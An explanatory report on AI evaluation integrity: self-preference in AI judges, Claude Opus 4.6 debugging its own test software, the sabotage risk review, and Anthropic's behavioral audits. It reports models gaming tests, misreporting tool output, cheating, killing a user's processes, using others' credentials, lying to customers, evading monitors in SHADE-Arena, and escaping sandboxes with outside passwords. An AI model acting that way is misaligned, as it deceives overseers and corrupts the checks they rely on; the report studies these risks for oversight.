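Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with requirements that leave more room for opinion. No program can check those requirements, so they used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the standard. Self-preference shifted models' total scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, while both Llama judges and Claude Haiku 4.5 were less likely to wrongly pass their own responses than those of other models. The bias was stronger for requirements that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit, which is a bad sign for safety audits because they mostly look for faults. It was also stronger for requirements about tone or emergency referrals than for those about factual accuracy.

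Judges that chose between two answers showed far more self-preference than judges that graded one answer at a time. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### Related models

In an audit, the judge is often a different model from the same family as the target. Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own family, using two sizes of model from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge graded its own text. Each family's judge compared text from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

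Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives the wrong answer here, because the difference closely tracks the quality of the family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, a difference of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it appears unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst, and the correlation between this measure of bias and answer quality was 0.95.

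The better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Judges from the other three families gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1%, and each got 7.6 points more from its own family's judge. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and it averaged 6.7 across the four families. The family effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for which answers two human raters had preferred.

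Familiarity seems to explain much of the family effect. On average, the judges gave each word fragment about twice the probability in text from their own family as in text from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. All of these models are old and anyone can download them, so the effect may differ in size in the models developers now use for audits.

In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, almost the same as the gap for their own answers alone. But that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not show how a judge treats the other model in its family.

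### Favoritism or a hard question

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies mostly measured something other than self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong probably lacks the knowledge to answer it, so it is also likely to choose badly between any two answers, whoever wrote them. A study that counts how often judges vote for their own wrong answers therefore tests each judge on the questions it is least able to judge.

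The control experiment replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the same correct answer for comparison. For example, when Qwen2.5 72B compared its own wrong answers with correct ones on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, it gave its own answers an average 62% probability of being better. It still gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference.

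The researchers repeated four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, with this control. Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the original self-preference remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. In the summary experiment, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less support than they gave to other models' weaker summaries.

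The control reduced self-preference by an average of 99% on mathematics, but by only 79% on general requests and 68% on questions that test truthfulness. Larger models kept more of their self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own wrong answers on MMLU by 23 points, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed no effect. This is relevant to audits because they use a large model to judge conduct that has no single correct answer. But some of the samples were very small, and none of the models is recent.

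The objection has little force against the equal-quality experiment, because a judge choosing between two equally good answers cannot make a mistake out of ignorance. Pombal and colleagues report that their effect remains after they control for task difficulty. The objection is stronger against the comparisons with outside judges, because a model that lacks a medical fact will leave it out of its answer and then fail to notice that it is missing, while a better-informed judge will mark the answer down. This may account for part of the 1.22 places.

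Missing a flaw does the same damage to a safety audit whether the judge favors its own family or can't recognize the flaw, but the remedies differ. An equally capable judge from another developer would correct for favoritism. It would help with the second problem only where it can recognize flaws that the first judge can't, and leading models make many of the same errors.

### Does the judge need to know whose work it is?

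In the medical study, hiding the names did not reduce the judges' preference for their own work. On the 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways, self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names visible. The judges seem to respond to the text itself, perhaps its style or way of reasoning, rather than to the names.

Experiments that change only the label have mostly found small effects. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers put a judge's own name on plans for defending a computer network. Over 108 comparisons with four judges, the average change in score was zero. *The Quiet Bundling*, a blog post about experiments with coding agents, describes a similar test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 graded 25 pieces of code that the researchers randomly attributed to Claude, to OpenAI's Codex, to a human programmer or to nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favored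 code with its own company's label, and both gave slightly better grades to code labeled as human-written. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can shift scores in either direction, and Anthropic's tests found slight leniency towards transcripts with Claude's name on them.

A label can have an effect only if the judge can identify its own name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, discovered by accident that some models cannot. They gave GPT-4o a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to put either "GPT" or "Claude" after each. In the public chat service, 90% of its choices favored GPT. Through the API, the channel that programmers use, the figure was 51%, no better than chance. The chat service opens every conversation with hidden instructions that apparently tell the model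 it is ChatGPT, and the API does not. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered that it was Claude 2.0.

This allowed the researchers to assign identities. GPT-4o again favored GPT in 91% of its choices when told that it was ChatGPT, but in fewer than 1% when told that it was Claude. The preference followed the assigned identity whether or not it was true, even when that identity was an invented model called Kingo.

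The same thing happened with more realistic-looking decisions. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assess job applicants who had praised one of the models, security software that ran on one of them, and the safety of medical chatbots. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly better ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave a GPT-powered medical chatbot an average safety rating of 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When it was told that it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. Gemini was less consistent, and in one test it rated a Claude-powered chatbot as safer than its own company's.

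Both models are now outdated, and newer ones may identify themselves more accurately. But the result is a reason for caution about the experiments that found no effect of labels. If the judge in such an experiment cannot identify itself by name, the experiment does not show how the same model behaves in a product that gives it its name.

### Leniency towards one's own last move

The layout of a conversation can suggest authorship much more strongly than a label does. Coding agents, for example, often write code and then check it in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the check. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

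In one experiment, ten models rated actions such as changes to software or the handling of suspicious emails. In one version, the user presented the action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other, the same action appeared as something the model itself had just done, and the user then asked how risky or correct it was.

The models were more lenient in the second version. In a test of code changes, the probability that a judge would rate a working change above a broken one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the change came from the model's own previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the change in a single reply. Ratings rose the most for broken code, which is what a judge most needs to catch.

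In another test, the files contained hidden instructions meant to make the model write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting code when it was presented as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had apparently just leaked the document itself. Large increases in the risk rating were five to ten times rarer than large decreases. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

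Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not produce this leniency, which fits the weak results for labels. The leniency was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and weak or absent when the researchers inserted another model's work into the conversation. A developer may therefore overlook the problem if it tests its judge on a fixed collection of other models' mistakes, finds that the judge works almost perfectly, and then uses it in a setting where it works less well.

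A judge that reads a finished transcript in a new conversation largely avoids this problem, but it still affects an agent that repairs test software and then has to judge in the same session whether the repair was sound. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so they don't show how strong the effect would be after hours of work.

### Choosing the judge

A model asked to design a test can also help its own family before any grading starts. The experiments in *The Quiet Bundling*, which total about 3,600 decisions, also cover this. The idea came from a university class whose instructor had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a "council" of models from five companies, and Claude Code always made Claude the chairman.

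The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.3, running in OpenAI's Codex, 30 situations that called for an authoritative judge, such as certifying an election, settling a contract dispute and reviewing the safety of an AI system. When the agents could name any model, both almost always named their own. When the instructions recommended a competitor, Codex often changed its choice, but Claude Code still chose Claude 92% of the time.

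The agents also favored their own developers when choosing suppliers. When asked to write a program that needed an AI model, Claude Code used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and Codex nearly always used OpenAI's. The researchers then used invented figures to describe the competitor's product as faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code stayed with Anthropic in 88% of cases.

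Most of Claude's preference for itself and Anthropic came from Claude Code, the software around the model. When the researchers used the same Claude Opus 4.6 through the API without Claude Code, it chose itself as judge over a recommended competitor only 7% of the time. It chose Anthropic as supplier in 22% of cases, even when nobody had praised the alternative. Claude Code includes instructions for using Anthropic's products, and in one chain of thought Claude cited them as a reason for ignoring the competitor's better figures. The researchers found no such explicit reasoning in the choice of judges, so the cause there is less certain.

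A developer that audits its own model would probably choose one of its own models as the judge anyway, so this habit may change little inside the company. It matters more for an outside evaluator that builds its tests with a developer's coding agent, because the evaluator may end up with that developer's model as the judge without choosing it. The same agents had graded code fairly, so a test of fairness in grading would not have revealed the problem. An evaluator can easily prevent it by naming the judge in the instructions and checking that the finished software uses that judge.

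### Judging safety, and judging a successor

Most of these experiments have AI judges rate the quality of summaries, code or advice. Few ask a judge whether another model behaved safely. One exception is *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children. *CAREBench* used several leading models as judges, tested those same models, and found no strong pattern of judges reporting fewer failures in their own family. This result is reassuring, but it comes from a secondary check on one type of risk.

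*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, warns of a conflict of interest when a model grades a safety-filtered version of itself or of a closely related model. Its evidence comes from general studies of self-preference. The medical chatbots in the experiment on assigned identities did not exist, so the judges rated a description rather than actual behavior.

None of these studies tests a model as the judge of its successor, the arrangement that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1. The nearest cases are pairs of larger and smaller models from the same generation. The judge might find its successor's text less familiar than its own, which would weaken the bias, or the developer might have trained the successor on text that the judge wrote, which would strengthen it. A developer could test this by planting known misconduct in transcripts from the new model and from an equally capable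 competitor, then having both the predecessor and an outside judge score all of them. If the predecessor missed more of the misconduct in the new model's transcripts than in the competitor's, and the outside judge did not, that would show family preference in the setting that matters for a release.

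## Claude Opus 4.6 repairs the software that tests it

A model that works on the software that runs safety tests can also affect a verdict before any judge sees a transcript. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the software that evaluated it, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure.

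Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could use such work to influence the tests that measure it. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not posed a significant risk and said it was developing mitigations. In its one-paragraph disclosure, Anthropic did not say which tests were involved, how many changes were made or who approved them.

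### How an innocent repair changes a score

Test software sets up a simulated computer, passes the model's commands to it, stops runs that take too long and checks the answers. Changing any of these functions can affect the score.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 simulated break-ins and requires stricter safeguards if it succeeds in 50 or more. With sound software, the model would succeed in 52. But the software has faults, and a coding agent that runs on the same model repairs them. This table shows the effect of each repair on its own:

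| Fault | Repair | Side effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few runs hang and delay the rest | Cut the time limit from 60 to 40 minutes | 4 slow successes now count as failures | 48 of 100, or 48% |
| 10 long runs crash when the log file fills up | Discard the 10 runs | 8 of them were successes | 44 of 90, or 49% |
| The checker rejects a correct password followed by a period | Accept any answer that contains the password | 3 answers that list hundreds of guesses now pass | 55 of 100, or 55% |

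The shorter time limit and the discarded runs each bring the model's score under the threshold. The looser check works against the developer here, but it would make the model look better in a test where a high score is desirable.

Nobody in this example wants a false result. The staff want the tests to finish before the launch and ask the agent to make that happen. Each repair makes an error message disappear and has a reasonable explanation. A code reviewer sees the new time limit but doesn't see the four successes it removes.

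Real scores also depend on the software around the model. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The model solved 57.5% of the tasks with one program connecting it to the computer and 64.7% with OpenAI's own program.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 gave reasons to check its repairs carefully. On coding tasks that were impossible by design, it took an improper shortcut 50% of the time, and 23% of the time when told to report the problem instead. It sometimes misreported the output of tools that had failed. During internal use, it once decided that a process it had started was broken and shut down all of that user's processes. But it took no improper shortcuts on a set of coding problems that had led earlier models to cheat. It was also better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at finding hidden bugs in code that passed its tests, although Opus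 4.5 graded the results.

### Why Anthropic considered the risk small

Anthropic's reasons were that its training practices are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals and that it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Its *Sabotage Risk Report*, which followed on February 10, sets out both arguments in detail. The report focuses on goals that a model would pursue consistently across many situations while trying to avoid discovery.

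The argument about training relies partly on experience. Many people had used earlier Claude models, including the similar Opus 4.5, without seeing signs of hidden goals. Anthropic also considers its training tasks too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. It had Opus 4.5 score the tasks for this risk from 0 to 100, and none scored above 18. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately tried to create misaligned models, small changes to normal training did not readily produce one with consistent or well-hidden goals.

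METR examined these arguments with access to an unredacted copy and some private information. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mostly accepted the argument about training, but thought Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's behavior to provide strong assurance. It also learned that the scoring had failed for 4% of the training tasks, though Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those tasks themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR says the only change Anthropic required was to reword one minor point.

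Both of Anthropic's reasons concern deliberate sabotage and do not rule out honest mistakes. METR noticed that Opus 4.6 often excused incomplete solutions as "directionally correct" or "unlikely to affect core functionality". On one set of long software tasks, it cheated in more than 10% of runs. A model with these habits could damage a test without intending to deceive anyone about its goals.

### Is the argument circular?

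If Opus 4.6 had corrupted the tests, they might have shown no evidence of dangerous goals for exactly that reason. A clean result therefore can't prove that the repairs were sound. How much this matters depends on how much of the evidence came through software that the model could have changed. Anthropic's disclosure does not list the changes, so this table shows only where a bad repair could have had an effect:

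| Evidence about Opus 4.6 | Source | Could a bad repair have affected it? |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,400 simulated investigations | Anthropic's audit software, with Claude models as investigator and judge | Yes |
| Review of several hundred thousand training transcripts | Anthropic's software, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reader | Yes |
| Studies of the model's internal activity | Anthropic, partly with a tool made from an early version of Opus 4.6 | Yes |
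| 362 investigations with Petri, a public version of the audit | Anthropic, with judge models from three developers | Partly |
| Hundreds of observations from internal use | Anthropic's staff | Hardly |
| Tests for sabotage of safety research | UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Simulated vending machine business | Andon Labs, a testing company | No |

The argument is partly circular because most of the evidence, by volume, came from Anthropic's own software. Staff observations are harder to distort because they came from using the model for ordinary work. Staff reported, for example, that the model had used another person's login credentials without permission, but they saw no systematic deception. The problem also mostly doesn't affect the argument about training, which is based mainly on experience with earlier models.

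Outside testing provided limited evidence. The UK institute tested an early version for three working days and found no sabotage, but warned that it could have missed a model that sabotages very rarely or waits until it is confident of not being caught. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests, but declined to give a formal assessment because Opus 4.6 so often remarked that it was being tested. Andon Labs found that the model lied to customers about refunds and tried to fix prices with competitors. This isn't evidence of a hidden goal, because the model may have been following its instructions to do whatever it took to maximize profits.

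METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A bad repair to the testing software could not have affected that evidence, but the evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### Could the model have hidden sabotage?

Anthropic's best answer to the charge of circularity is that Opus 4.6 very probably could not have hidden dangerous goals from so many different checks. It made careless errors, such as miscalculating dates and accidentally deleting files, even in the kind of work it was best trained for. In the SHADE-Arena experiment, Anthropic told the model to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work without alerting a weaker monitor model. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning and 16% when it worked without written reasoning.

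If each covert change to the test software had an 18% chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others, five changes would all go unnoticed about once in 5,000 attempts. But a single change to code that many tests share might be enough, and it would go unnoticed 18% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since the tasks in SHADE-Arena differ from repairing test software.

Anthropic has also tested its methods on models it deliberately made misaligned. A person working with an automated auditor correctly identified three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless versions. However, Anthropic had not trained these three models to hide what they were doing, and they were weaker than Opus 4.6.

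METR at least mostly accepted three of Anthropic's four main claims, but was uncertain about the other, that Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding such goals. Its main concern was that the model could recognize artificial tests and behave better in them. Anthropic also told METR privately that the SHADE-Arena experiment had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not explain what caused the problems.

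Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a developer would see no deception whether a model was honest or had become good enough at deceiving it. He thought releasing Opus 4.6 was probably fine, but doubted that the same procedures would reveal a problem with a much stronger successor.

Other critics also worried more about the trend than about Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who praised Anthropic for publishing so much but wrote that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". Wildeford wants independent evaluators with real authority. Mowshowitz also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but objected to Anthropic evaluating its own models as the stakes rise. He added that critics should not punish only the most open company, because others may disclose less.

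### OpenAI's account of the same practice

OpenAI presented similar work as an achievement that same week. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and "diagnose test results and evaluations". Engineers also used Codex to adapt the software that connects the model to its tools.

In one case, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did in each turn of a conversation. The model devised simple text searches to estimate how often users responded positively or negatively and how often it had to ask for clarification. It ran the searches on all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that it made more progress per turn. The model had therefore designed the measure that it used to reach a favorable conclusion about itself. The conclusion may well be correct, but the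 announcement mentions no independent check.

This question was about product quality, not safety, and OpenAI does not specify whether the evaluations the model helped diagnose included safety tests. The announcement does not discuss any risk to the integrity of the tests, though readers would expect less about such risks in a product announcement than in a system card. But GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability, so mistakes in its safety tests could have had serious consequences.

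### Safeguards for test software

In the break-in example, a rule requiring staff to repeat crashed runs rather than discard them would have prevented the second error. Keeping a frozen copy of the original software would let staff run the same tasks before and after each repair and see which scores changed. If the original software can't finish every run, they can still compare the runs it completed. A reviewer who does not know the scores could then decide whether each repair is justified.

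Another check is to run an older model through the repaired software. Anthropic does something similar in its behavioral audit. It updates the software for each generation, but uses the same investigator, judge and instructions for all the models it compares. If a repair affects every model equally, the older model's score will change too. But the check can miss repairs that affect only the new model. For example, Opus 4.6 tended to spend more time exploring than Opus 4.5, so a shorter time limit might lower only Opus 4.6's score.

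For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic kept the official time limits and published the code it had written to run the test. It also ran every task 15 times, in three batches at different times, to reduce the effect of temporary faults. These steps make the result easier for others to reproduce.

Anthropic also documented a correction in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. An improved check found that the model had solved 11 problems in an unintended way on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find facts online. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and ran those problems again. Only 5 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score for a team of agents fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. BrowseComp is not a safety test, but the same kind of public record would be useful for safety tests.

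Anthropic lists monitoring of pull requests (proposed code changes) among its general safeguards against sabotage. It also had Opus 4.5 check about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took in Claude Code during internal testing. If the actions are picked at random, the monitor has a 10% chance of checking the suspicious action in a repair that involves only one, and a 41% chance of checking at least one if there are five. METR recommended checking close to 100% of actions, and testing the monitoring and code review by trying to get bad changes past them. It also advised using several different AI models for important reviews, having people verify the models' judgments, and setting aside some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve the model.

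It is less clear what became of the mitigations Anthropic promised. The February disclosure names none, and METR did not discuss the repairs to the test software in its review. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing the changes Opus 4.6 made, who approved each one, and the scores before and after.

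## Claude as investigator and judge in Anthropic's behavioral audits

Anthropic's broadest test of model behavior, the automated behavioral audit, uses Claude models both to question a new model and to grade it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview went through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of that model's system card. By September, the audit had nearly doubled in size, with about 4,100 sessions and 2,100 scenarios for Mythos 5.1.

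The results support some of Anthropic's most prominent claims. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic called it the company's "most aligned model to date" on the audit.

### How a session works

Every session starts with a short description of a scenario. Petri, the public version of the audit, works in much the same way. In one of its sample descriptions, Anthropic tells the investigator never to reveal what it is doing and adds, "Try to get the target to act misaligned." Other Petri descriptions specify which tools the investigator should use at each step.

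Suppose the investigator receives a description of a test to see whether the target would delete a colleague's files without the required approval. The investigator writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user who wants more disk space, and makes up the files. It can insert replies that the target never wrote, such as a promise to delete everything by noon, to see whether the target continues in the same way. If the target behaves well, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try again with a more impatient user. It also has a reference library on AI safety, recent news and how Anthropic's staff use Claude, which helps it invent convincing details.

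The investigator can also connect the target to a real but isolated computer, which may run a simple desktop or a program such as Claude Code. Some scenarios resume real sessions in which a model acted destructively or recklessly, to see how the new model would continue.

The judge then reads the transcript and scores it on a scale up to 10. Anthropic reports results for 60 qualities, from help with biological weapons to warmth and humor. The judge scores nearly all of them in every session, even those that have little to do with the scenario, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The average for a fault therefore depends heavily on how many scenarios invite it. Anthropic warns that the scores are often hard to interpret on their own and are useful mainly for comparing models.

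Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to believe people who claimed, without proof, that they had permission for something harmful. It was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had finished a task.

### Which models and people did the work

The audit is only one part of Anthropic's assessment of how Mythos 5.1 behaves. Claude models did much of the work in the other parts too:

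| Task | Model | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating in the audit | Mythos 5 and a variant without safeguards | Wrote most of the scenario descriptions |
| Judging the audit | Mythos 5 | Read hundreds of transcripts from the whole assessment |
| Looking for cheating during training | Opus 4.8 | Noticed that some computer tasks rewarded bad behavior |
| Comparing the model's internal activity with its words | A Claude model, version not given | Reviewed the findings after Claude had grouped them |
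| Checking 800 transcripts for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities | An unnamed "grader model" | Not stated |

Both investigators ran each conversation scenario once. Anthropic does not explain why it uses the variant without safeguards, but an ordinary Claude model might refuse to play a convincing fraudster.

In its description of the audit, Anthropic doesn't say how often the human readers agreed with the judge. Reading a few hundred transcripts can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. If the judge overlooked serious misconduct in 1% of sessions, a person who read 300 random transcripts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If it overlooked misconduct in 0.1% of sessions, the chance would be only 26%. Anthropic chose its transcripts in several ways, not purely at random, which may have improved the odds.

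Mythos 5, the judge, scored its own behavior worse overall than Opus 5's or Mythos 5.1's, so any self-preference was too weak to put it ahead of them. Self-preference could still have narrowed the gap, in which case Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 by more than Anthropic reported.

### Anthropic's own test for leniency

Anthropic also tests whether Claude judges a transcript more leniently when it believes that Claude wrote it. The Mythos Preview system card already had a section on this. For the September card, Anthropic used transcripts of unacceptable behavior, such as misleading answers or unauthorized actions. Claude graded each transcript twice, once with instructions that named an instance of Claude as the author and once with instructions that named another leading model. Because the transcript is the same both times, the difference between the two scores measures leniency and not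 the transcript's quality.

In April, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, measurably favored Claude, according to *Section 4b*, another part of the summary of the Mythos Preview card. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview favored Claude by less than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, and Sonnet 4.6 fell between those two and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.7 later showed favoritism again. Anthropic found no clear sign of it in the models that followed until Mythos 5.1, which was 0.1 points more lenient when told that Claude was the author.

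Anthropic calls the effect in Mythos 5.1 clear, which seems to mean it was unlikely to be chance, not that it was large. The effect falls within the range that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed in April, so the published figures give no reason to think Mythos 5.1 is a more biased judge than those two.

The test measures only how Claude responds to a statement about who wrote a transcript, but independent experiments suggest that judges respond mostly to the text itself. A judge could pass Anthropic's test and still be too generous towards Claude's style or way of reasoning. The test also cannot detect a fault that the judge fails to recognize. If Claude considers a vague answer honest enough whoever wrote it, the two scores will be identical and the measured leniency will be zero.

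### Could 0.1 points change a verdict?

A shift of this size almost certainly did not affect the September verdict. Mythos 5.1 showed the leniency, but Mythos 5 judged the audit. The audit also compared Claude models with each other, so even a lenient judge would probably have favored them all to a similar degree.

The leniency that Anthropic measured would also have very little effect on an average score. Mythos Preview averaged about 1.4 for misaligned behavior, where 1 is the best possible score. It would get exactly 1.4 if a tenth of its sessions scored 5 and the rest scored 1. In that case, marking each bad session 0.1 points too low would lower the average from 1.40 to 1.39. But if the judge completely missed the misconduct in a quarter of the bad sessions and gave those a 1, the average would fall to 1.30, a drop ten times as large.

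An average shift can also hide a few large errors. A judge that gives whole-number scores could produce an average difference of 0.1 by scoring 1 in 10 transcripts one point too low, or by scoring 1 in 50 five points too low, which would turn a serious case into a minor one. The second pattern would be much worse if Anthropic's staff used the scores to decide which transcripts to read. Publishing the spread of the differences as well as their average would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

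The leniency would matter more in a comparison between Claude and a competitor's model, because it would help only Claude. It could also matter if a release rule set a fixed limit and a model came very close to it. Anthropic does not describe any such limit for the audit. Its judgment that the risk is low draws on many kinds of evidence, so a small error in one score matters less, but outsiders also have a harder time working out what would have changed the verdict.

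### The rule in Claude's constitution

Anthropic asks Claude to evaluate other models, including its copies and successors, as instructed and without special leniency. This instruction appears in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have.

Training a model to follow this rule can discourage deliberate favoritism. It gives a judge that knows it is grading Claude a clear reason not to be lenient when it otherwise might be. The leniency test checks for roughly this kind of favoritism, and most recent Claude models have passed it. But Anthropic also trains Mythos 5.1 to act in line with the constitution, and that model still showed a slight bias. A judge could also overcorrect and grade Claude too harshly.

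The rule cannot help a judge that doesn't recognize a fault. The constitution is also part of the judge's standard, since one of the 60 scores measures whether the target violated the constitution's letter or spirit. If the target and the judge had both learned the same mistaken reading of a passage, that score would not reveal the mistake.

### Do related judges agree for the wrong reasons?

The general objection to the audit is that the investigator, the judge and the target come from the same model family and may share blind spots. The investigator may never try an approach that would expose a fault, and the judge might miss the same fault if it appeared. Anthropic acknowledged in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 that some of the scores might reflect the biases of Opus 4.7, which assigned them.

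Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raised a related problem after studying Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview. It argues that a developer's training and testing may fail together, so the tests may not reveal that training has produced a badly behaved model. If a model did come out of training with bad goals, that would itself be a reason to trust the developer's assessment less than other evidence suggests.

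With a few marked exceptions, Anthropic does not test a model with the same software, prompts or detailed scenarios that it used in training. This makes it less likely that a model has simply learned to do well on the test. But the judge is still not independent, because Anthropic trained it too.

The best reply to the objection is that the scores serve mainly to compare models, and a judge that is equally lenient towards every Claude model still ranks them correctly. The September results fit this reply reasonably well, since the judge rated its own successor's behavior slightly worse than Opus 5's.

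The reply works only if the judge stays the same. Garg (2026) found in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that judges whose training gave them different characters score identical stories differently, so readers cannot safely compare scores from two cards with different judges. Comparison also cannot reveal a fault that the whole family shares. Anthropic came across such a fault while training Mythos 5.1, when people noticed that some computer tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password and rewarded it for guessing one. In a new test with other tasks, every Claude model Anthropic tested guessed at passwords in 100% of runs, so ranking the models by how often they guessed would have shown no difference between them.

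A person found this problem by reading transcripts. According to Anthropic, computer tasks are so complicated that classifier models often cannot tell whether an action counts as cheating. Anthropic then checked all of the computer tasks and found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed those tasks from future training until it could improve them.

Tests outside the audit can also correct its picture of a model. The judge found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier models. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than any Claude model since Mythos Preview. It would claim that the moon landing was fake when its instructions called for this, while noting in its reasoning that the claim was false but probably did little harm. The two results do not contradict each other, because they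 cover different situations, but a reader who saw only the audit would have come away with too favorable an impression of the model's honesty.

### Adding judges from other developers

Anthropic has already tried using judges from different developers on a smaller scale. In its Petri tests of Mythos Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were the investigators, according to *Petri*, a summary of how the tool works. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the transcripts from 362 scenarios, and Anthropic averaged their scores.

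Averaging the three judges' scores makes it harder for one judge to hide a fault. Suppose a transcript deserves a 6, but the Claude judge sees nothing wrong and gives it a 1. If the other two judges give it a 6, the average is 4.3, which is still high enough to attract attention. But the average does not show which judge disagreed. Separate results for each judge would let readers see whether the Claude judge was consistently more generous to Claude models than the other two were.

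The same approach would be harder to use for the full audit, because some sessions contain Anthropic's internal code. But Anthropic also has about 720 scenarios that consist only of conversation, with no real computer. Sending those transcripts to a competitor's model would probably expose much less confidential material. Outsiders can also run such tests themselves with Petri. Its current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a joint project with a team at the UK AI Security Institute and comes with more than 170 scenarios.

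These measures would not make the judges fully independent, since leading models from different developers share many errors. They would mainly help with faults specific to Claude.

### What the audit does not cover

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the September audit:

- Simulated situations may not develop as real ones would.
- Flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to the target that it is in a test.
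- The audit includes few very long tasks, although a model may misbehave only after many steps.
- The investigator plays any other AI agents in a scenario, which may not show how a group of real agents would behave.
- Most sessions are in English, so the scores give too little weight to misconduct that is more common in other languages.
- After a user gets past the model's safeguards, the audit mostly looks at whether the model helps with misuse, and not at subtler changes in its behavior.
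- The audit has too few tasks that the target cannot complete without breaking out of its isolated computer.

All seven concern the scenarios, not the judge. Even a perfect judge would fix none of them, because it can only grade what the investigator shows it. Anthropic made progress on the last one within about two months. For Mythos 5.2, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios on a deliberately weakened system. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the system in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The September audit had already found that Mythos 5.1 tried to escape less often than Mythos 5, but only a test designed for the purpose showed that it would still do so in about a fifth of such cases.

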